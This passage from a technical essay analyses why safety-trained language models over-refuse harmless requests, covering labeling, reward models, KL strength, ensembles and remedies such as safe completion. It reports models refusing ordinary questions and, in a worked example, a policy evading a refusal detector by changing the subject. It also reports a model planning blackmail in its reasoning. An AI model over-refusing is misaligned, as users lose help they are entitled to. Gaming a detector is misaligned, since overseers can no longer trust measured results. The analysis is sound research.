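A training stage's name doesn't indicate what the stage rewards. Tülu 3's last stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, so a change in refusals there would be weak evidence about labelers' preferences. The DPO stage before it is more relevant because it uses preference pairs.

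### Changing the data

Changing the data can affect refusals as much as changing the method. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned their first model on two other safety datasets. It refused 59% of the harmful AIR-Bench requests after SFT on STAR-1, but only 41% and 25% after SFT on the other two. The choice of dataset thus made a difference of up to 34 points, while switching from SFT to reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts made a difference of seven. The choice of examples may not account for the whole gap between datasets, because the researchers trained for five passes through STAR-1 but only one through each of the others, which are larger.

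Evidence on harmless prompts comes from a method that uses no reinforcement learning. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of rules, had it use them to reason about each request, and then fine-tuned it on its own filtered responses. They noticed that a list of only safety rules made the model too cautious, so they added general rules about being helpful. Removing the general rules had the following effect.

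| Starting model | Over-refusal, all rules | Over-refusal, safety rules only | Safe responses to attacks, all rules | Safe responses to attacks, safety rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 11.6% | 15.9% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 18.7% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

The safety rules alone, just a few sentences of guidance, raised over-refusal by four to five points and made the models no safer. The training method was the same with and without them.

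Meta also saw more false refusals as it tuned Llama 2 on more of its safety data. To generate safer training responses, Meta put a safety instruction before the prompt, then trained the model to respond the same way without the instruction. Applying this method to ordinary helpful prompts caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial prompts, and only where its safety reward model scored the new response higher than the old one. A reward model therefore helped choose the examples that Llama 2 imitated, which is another reason not to treat its SFT data as independent of preference training.

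### Lambert's objection

Lambert argues that training methods and data curation guidelines together produced the balance between safety and other abilities that developers wanted. On this view, a 2023 model's excessive refusals may have reflected its developers' priorities. He adds that finished models can differ from what developers intended, and that developers have become better at controlling the outcome.

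The STAR-S results support him, since changing the guidelines alone changed over-refusal. An observation by Mu and colleagues about vague instructions also supports him. Some of their annotators, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. An optimizer that strengthened this preference would have been working as intended on badly specified labels.

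Someone who believes in amplification can accept all this and still argue that optimization determines how much the refusal rate changes, even if the guidelines determine whether it rises or falls. If labelers choose refusals 55% of the time, their guidelines explain why the policy refuses more often, but explaining why its refusal rate should rise from 5% to 74% also requires knowing the KL coefficient and the starting policy.

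The reply is right about the size but oversimplifies the direction. OpenAI's annotators were told to rate unnecessary refusals low, yet the first policy trained on their ratings refused everything. The outcome depended on which comparisons ended up in the data. Similarly, the developers of the model that wouldn't explain how to score a goal had left harmless prompts out of the training set, though they had no guideline against football questions. A developer with sensible guidelines, labelers who follow them and a working optimizer can therefore still get blanket refusal because of a gap in the data.

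### An experiment to separate the accounts

None of these studies varied the labelers' preference for refusals while keeping everything else the same. The direct test proposed earlier would do that, and with a few additions it could also distinguish between the accounts. The starting policy would again refuse 5% of harmless sensitive prompts and generate the response pairs. Refusals would win 50%, 52%, 55% or 60% of the mixed pairs, and $\tau$ would be 1, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02.

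A further arm would use SFT alone, training the starting policy to imitate the winning response from every pair. The pairs must be sampled at the policy's natural refusal rate. If the researcher used only mixed pairs, half or more of the winners would be refusals, and the model would learn to refuse at least 50% of the time just by imitating them. With natural sampling, 9.5% of pairs are mixed and 0.25% contain two refusals, so the share of winners that are refusals is

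$$0.0025 + 0.095\,p$$

where $p$ is the refusals' win rate in mixed pairs. This gives the SFT column below. The other columns come from the odds formula, assuming equally spread scores.

| Refusals win | SFT on winners | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.05$ | $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 52% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 10% | 21% | 74% |
| 55% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 28% | 74% | 99.9% |
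| 60% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 75% | 99.4% | >99.9% |

If amplification is the only effect, imitating the winning responses should barely change the refusal rate, even at a 60% preference, because most pairs contain no refusal. Strongly optimizing a reward learned from the same labels should change it greatly.

The other explanations depend on refusals of harmful prompts, so the researcher should run every experiment twice, once with harmful prompts added and once without. Every run that includes harmful prompts should have the same number of them, and a refusal should always be the preferred response to them. The explanations then predict different results for harmless prompts.

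| Runs that include harmful prompts | Amplification of the preference | A crude rule learned by imitation | Spread during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, any preference | 5–6% | Well above 6%, about the same at every preference | 5–6% |
| $\tau = 1$, 50% preference | 5% | 5% | Slightly above 5% |
| $\tau = 1$, 52–60% preference | 5.4–7.3% | 5% | The same as at 50% |
| $\tau \le 0.1$, 50% preference | 5% | 5% | Rises as $\tau$ falls |
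| $\tau \le 0.1$, 52–60% preference | 10% to over 99.9%, as in the first table | 5% | The same rise as at 50% |

The imitation account predicts no change in the reinforcement learning runs because they start from the 5% policy, which has not yet imitated any of the new refusals. Without the harmful prompts, both rival accounts predict about 5% throughout, apart from a slight rise in the SFT arm caused by the labels themselves. Amplification predicts the same figures with or without the harmful prompts.

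More than one account is probably partly right. Because optimization multiplies the odds of refusing, the researcher can separate the effects by comparing log-odds. Suppose that at $\tau = 0.05$, with harmful prompts included, the refusal rate ends at 15% when labelers have no preference and 80% when they prefer refusals 55% of the time. The log-odds rise by 1.2 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. Spread would then account for about 1.2 of the 4.3, and the labelers' preference for the other 3.1, which is less than the 4.0 the formula predicts.

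#### Making the comparison fair

The labels must be simulated because no group of people will prefer refusals exactly 52% of the time. One way is to score every response with an existing reward model, add a constant to the refusals' scores so that they win the required share of mixed pairs, and use the resulting probabilities as labels. The comparisons between answers stay the same in all four sets.

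Drawing a simulated winner for each pair would be riskier. With 4,900 mixed pairs (about 52,000 pairs in total at this refusal rate), a true preference of 50% could easily come out as 51.4%. At $\tau = 0.02$, that error alone would raise the predicted refusal rate from 5% to 46%. Training the reward models on the probabilities avoids this sampling error, but the researcher would still need to measure each model's reward gap on new pairs and correct the predictions.

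The SFT arm needs a large test because distinguishing a 5% refusal rate from 6% takes about 8,000 responses from each model. The reinforcement learning runs should also save checkpoints at several values of KL divergence, since a run that stops before amplification appears could be mistaken for evidence against it.

No published study seems to have carried out this experiment. The work by Kim and colleagues comes closest, with several training methods, five mixtures of prompts, and an SFT run on the half of 16 responses with the highest reward. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote those responses, and the experiment varied the share of harmful prompts instead of the preference for refusals. Their training times suggest that the experiment proposed here would be manageable. Each of their models had 1.5 billion parameters and took five to ten hours to train on four graphics cards. Testing four preferences,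 each with four values of $\tau$ and an SFT arm, would take 20 runs, or 40 to test them both with and without harmful prompts. One such machine could finish the 40 runs in between one and two and a half weeks.

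## Choosing what to change

A developer whose model over-refuses can change the labels, the reward, the optimizer or the training prompts. Each remedy addresses a different cause. Weaker optimization won't remove refusals that the model learned during SFT, and new instructions to labelers won't help much if the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model.

Any of these remedies can also make the model answer requests it should refuse. Suppose a remedy cuts refusals of harmless prompts from 20% to 7% and refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 85%. The log-odds of refusing fall by 1.2 on both, which suggests that the model has become less cautious overall without getting better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Developers therefore need to count refusals on both kinds, and they need a larger sample of harmful prompts. Distinguishing a model that answers 2% of harmful prompts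 from one that answers 4% takes about 1,140 responses from each model.

### Labels

In 2022, Anthropic instructed raters to choose the more harmful response, so a stock refusal did as well as a thoughtful one. If raters instead choose the best response, a reply that explains its objection can beat a stock refusal on a harmful prompt, and a good answer can beat both on a harmless prompt.

The instructions should also specify how to rank a refusal of a harmless request. One possible order, from best to worst, is a full answer, a partial answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a bare refusal. Labelers need to know where wrong answers rank too, since an honest "I don't know" can be better than a confident false answer.

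Under the odds formula, a small change in the labels can be enough, because optimization lowers the refusal rate once refusals win even slightly less than half of the mixed pairs.

New instructions can fail because the data contains too few mixed pairs, as happened in the OpenAI run where the model refused everything. The developer has to add those pairs deliberately.

Labelers can also mistake a harmful prompt for a harmless one and apply the wrong ranking. If refusals then win only 45% of the time on such prompts, a policy that initially refuses half of them ends up refusing 12% at $\tau = 0.1$. Labelers should therefore judge whether the prompt is harmful before comparing the responses, so the developer can check that judgment separately.

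The choice of labeler may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people label responses to their own prompts, because they favour replies that share their beliefs. The effect on refusals could be the opposite, since people who ask a question usually want it answered. Letting people label responses to their own harmless prompts might reduce the tilt toward refusal, but doing the same with harmful prompts could reward compliance.

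### The smallest correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues think developers often can't remove human bias from the labels, so they propose correcting the reward. Applied to refusals, their method subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every refusal of a harmless prompt. The ideal policy's odds of refusing then become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0} \times e^{-\lambda/\tau}$$

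where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ among the starting policy's refusals and answers. To keep the odds where they started, the last two factors must multiply to 1, which gives

$$\lambda = \tau \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, optimization would lower the refusal rate anyway, and the penalty is zero.

When the scores of refusals and answers have the same spread, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$ and the penalty equals the reward gap. With a 55% win rate, both are 0.20 for any $\tau$.

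Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that refuse no more often than the starting policy, this correction produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the uncorrected policy. The penalty scales down the probability of every refusal by the same factor. This changes how often the policy refuses but not the relative probabilities among its answers, so the policy keeps what it learned about writing good ones.

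If the scores are normally distributed with unequal spreads, the penalty depends on $\tau$:

$$\lambda = \text{gap} + \frac{s_R^2 - s_A^2}{2\tau}$$

With a gap of 0.20, standard deviations of 0.3 for refusals and 0.2 for answers, and $\tau = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.45. Subtracting only the gap would leave a large rise in refusals. The penalty depends on $\tau$, so a developer who changes $\tau$ has to recalculate it.

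The correction also preserves any over-refusal the model learned earlier, so a policy that refuses 20% of harmless prompts after SFT will still refuse 20%. Reaching a lower target requires an extra penalty of $\tau$ times the log of the starting odds divided by the target odds. Going from 20% to 5% at $\tau = 0.1$ adds 0.16, which brings the total penalty in the 55% example to 0.36.

#### One penalty for many prompts

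Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average refusal rate constant. A constant average can hide differences between prompts. Suppose the gap is +0.20 on half the harmless prompts and −0.20 on the rest, with 5% refusals at the start and $\tau = 0.05$. A penalty of 0.16 keeps the overall rate at 5%, but the policy refuses 10% of the first half and almost none of the second. Measuring refusals separately for each kind of prompt would show the difference.

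#### The detector

The correction needs a detector of unwarranted refusals, which must determine whether the prompt is harmless and whether the response refuses it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy optimized against a noisy detector may exploit its errors.

Suppose the detector misses one refusal in ten, perhaps because the policy declines by changing the subject. At $\tau = 0.05$, the penalty of 0.20 cancels the advantage of the refusals the detector catches, but the missed ones keep theirs and become about 55 times as likely relative to answers. The true refusal rate rises from 5% to 25%, while the rate the detector measures falls from 4.5% to 3.5%. The developer therefore needs to check the result another way, such as by having people read a sample of responses.

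The detector can also misclassify a harmful prompt as harmless and penalize a correct refusal. If labelers prefer refusing such a prompt 90% of the time, a small penalty lowers the gap from 2.2 to 2.0, and optimization still favours refusal. A flat penalty of 3 would reverse the preference, and a policy that began by refusing half of these prompts would end up refusing about 0.03% of them at $\tau = 0.1$.

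Shapira and colleagues proved their correction but did not test it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. OpenAI's rule-based rewards similarly lower the scores of unwarranted refusals, but their weights come from ranked examples, not from the correction.

### Rewarding helpfulness within safety limits

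OpenAI changed the reward more broadly for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could go wrong, using two requests for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the more technical-sounding request and flatly refused the other.

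The new method, safe completion, judges the response instead. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation makes $s$ zero and cancels the whole reward. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

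This reward discourages bare refusals of harmless prompts. If a full answer has $h = 0.9$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$, and both are perfectly safe, the answer's reward is 0.8 higher. At $\tau = 0.1$, that difference would divide the odds of refusing by about 3,000.

#### What changed in OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differed in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. In the controlled pair, the version trained with safe completion gave safer responses to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on benign and malicious ones. They also report that safe completion made responses substantially more helpful and violations less severe.

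The method replaces some hard refusals with partial answers and offers of alternatives, but it can also replace compliance with a refusal. On the firework question, o3 gave the details, while GPT-5 declined to give them, suggested safety standards and offered to draft a checklist. Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness. Neither grade measures how often a model refuses, so higher helpfulness could come from fewer refusals or from better ones. A tester should count full answers, partial answers and refusals separately, and should not rely on keyword matching to tell them apart.

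Over-refusal can persist if the safety grader scores harmless answers too low. Suppose it gives a harmless answer $s = 0.5$. The answer's reward falls to 0.45, and a polite refusal with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ earns a higher reward. Training would then favour well-written refusals of a harmless question.

#### When partial answers are unsafe

Safe completion can fail on harmful requests too. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, plus four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. They found that high-level answers to the original dual-use questions were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were much less likely to be unsafe.

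Uppaal and colleagues scored responses by multiplying safety by helpfulness, as OpenAI's reward does, but they rated each response as either safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 0.56. Models can safely give little help on malicious prompts, so even an ideal model would probably average below 1. When a model responded safely to both the benign and dual-use versions of a prompt, the dual-use response scored only 0.04 lower. Most of the lost score on dual-use prompts therefore came from unsafe responses rather than excessive caution.

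The ranking may not be fully reliable, because GPT-5.4 generated the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, graded the responses. Matched prompts like these are still a good way to test a remedy. They show whether the same model answers the benign version of a request and withholds dangerous help from the malicious one, which separate averages for benign and malicious prompts can hide.

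### Weaker optimization

Raising $\tau$ reduces amplification whatever labelers prefer. In the 55% example, $\tau$ must be at least 0.27 to keep a 5% refusal rate from rising above 10%, which is well above the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1.

The main drawback of raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.27 to reduce refusals of harmless prompts is that it also weakens the effect of other mild preferences. If labelers prefer refusals 90% of the time on clearly harmful prompts, the policy still almost always refuses them at $\tau = 0.27$. But if labelers prefer refusals only 60% of the time on less obvious harmful prompts, and the policy starts by refusing 20% of them, it ends up refusing 53% at $\tau = 0.27$, compared with 94% at $\tau = 0.1$.

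Stopping early has a similar effect, since Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty behaved much like early stopping. The developer can choose the last checkpoint with an acceptable refusal rate on harmless prompts, then test it on harmful ones. But raising the refusal rate from 5% to 28% takes a KL divergence of only about 0.3 nats on the affected prompts, so this may happen before the policy improves much elsewhere. If so, stopping in time would lose most of the benefit of training.

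### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, so the policy gains less from any one model's mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's gold-model experiment with five proxy models trained on the same data, each with a different random seed. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

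"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways to combine scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from the average. Under best-of-n, the last two methods showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 samples. When some preference labels were flipped, the average alone did not prevent overoptimization.

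Under PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final score. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

These results are good evidence that ensembles can limit the exploitation of random errors. But all five models learned from the same labels, so an ensemble keeps any preference for refusals that those labels contain.

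#### How caution about the reward can favour refusing

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so refusals gain no advantage from having a reliable score. An uncertainty penalty makes the objective risk-averse, which turns that reliability into an advantage.

Suppose the ensemble's scores for a refusal average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models, and its scores for a better answer average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The models might agree more about refusals because refusals use stock phrases that appeared in the training data. The table compares the two responses under different scoring methods. The last row gives the expected minimum score, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

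| Score used for training | Refusal | Answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.000 | 0.200 | Answer, by 0.200 |
| Average minus 0.6 × standard deviation | −0.060 | −0.100 | Refusal, by 0.040 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | −0.005 | 0.075 | Answer, by 0.080 |
| Lowest of five models | −0.116 | −0.381 | Refusal, by 0.265 |

If all refusals and answers had these scores, a policy starting at 5% refusals with $\tau = 0.05$ would end at 0.1% using the average score. Subtracting 0.6 standard deviations from the average would give about 10% refusals, and using the lowest score would give 91%.

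Coste and colleagues subtracted the variance, and a weight of 0.5 worked best for them under best-of-n. In this example, the refusal would win only with a weight above 0.83. That threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, so a weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily safe for another reward model.

Coste and colleagues did not measure refusals, and these scores are invented, so the example shows only a possible side effect. A developer can check for it by comparing the ensemble's disagreement on refusals with its disagreement on answers, after subtracting each model's average score for the prompt, since only differences in score have meaning. A push towards refusal may be welcome on harmful prompts, which is another reason to measure harmful and harmless prompts separately.

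### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

When refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones, the training data should include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and answering them should be rewarded. Adding more ordinary helpfulness prompts, as Anthropic did in 2022, may help less, because a policy can answer all of them and still refuse any prompt that contains the word "kill".

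This remedy can also go too far. In Xue's reinforcement learning runs, the matched examples made the model answer more of the harmful prompts as well as more of the harmless ones. Some of the lookalikes may turn out to be harmful, so the developer should review them before rewarding the model for answering.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, combined such prompts with a more unusual reward. They argue that safety-trained models often reason their way to a refusal they would have given anyway. To address this, they have the model think through the harmful reading of a request before answering, hoping it will get better at recognizing when there is also a harmless one.

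They started from the small SFT model that Kim and colleagues used in the comparison of training methods. Half of the new training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and 10% of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for being more harmful, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safer. On harmless prompts, the reward combined a general reward model with a judge that discouraged refusals.

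Adding the two rewards together for the whole response failed. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Ignoring responses whose answers were already fully safe made the reasoning less harmful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response worked as intended.

#### The refusal results

Kim and Kumar measured compliance on harmless prompts from XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject. They also measured safety on harmful prompts modified by two automated attacks, and combined the two rates into one score.

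| Training or model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| Earlier model with 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |

The first three models have 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar conclude that separate rewards reduce over-refusal without making the model less safe. They also forced models to begin with harmful reasoning written by another model. On one set of harmful prompts, the final answers scored 0.901 for safety with separate rewards and 0.869 with a reward for the answer alone.

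The combined score is a poor measure of over-refusal. It is the quadratic mean of the safety and compliance rates (the square root of the average of their squares), so a model that refused everything, with perfect safety and no compliance, would still score 0.71. A developer should compare the two rates separately.

The first three models also trained on the same prompts, so the differences between them reflect the rewards and don't show how much the OR-Bench prompts helped. Measuring that would require a run with the same rewards but with ordinary harmless prompts instead of the OR-Bench ones.

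Rewarding harmful reasoning creates another risk. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model planned how to blackmail someone before refusing to help. If users can see the reasoning, a safety test has to cover both the reasoning and the final answer.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

The table lists a first remedy for each symptom. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change worked. The harmful prompts in each check should include borderline cases as well as obvious ones.

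| Symptom on harmless prompts | Likely link | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals are common before reinforcement learning | SFT data | Remove unwarranted refusals and add answers to prompts that resemble harmful ones | Refusals fall on new lookalikes, and the model answers no more harmful prompts |
| Labelers prefer refusals in mixed pairs | Labeling instructions | Ask for the best response and say how to rank refusals | Refusals lose most mixed pairs on harmless prompts and still win on harmful ones |
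| Labelers prefer answers, but the reward model prefers refusals | Reward model data | Add mixed pairs and retrain | On new pairs, the reward gap is negative for harmless prompts and positive for harmful ones |
| The reward gap is small and positive, and refusals rise as $\tau$ falls | Optimization of a mild preference | Apply the smallest correction, or use a larger $\tau$ if no reliable detector exists | People reading the responses find fewer refusals of harmless prompts and no more harmful answers |
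| Refusals score highly with one reward model but not with others trained on the same labels | Errors in one reward model | Use an ensemble | Disagreement between models is similar for refusals and answers, and neither kind of prompt gets worse |
| Refusals rise although the reward gap is zero or negative | Spread from harmful prompts | Add harmless lookalikes to reinforcement learning | The model answers the benign version of a matched prompt and still declines the malicious one |
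| Measured refusals fall, but users get vague or evasive replies | Refusal detector or safety grader | Correct the detector or grader using responses that people have labelled | Full answers to harmless prompts increase, and partial answers to harmful ones give no dangerous help |
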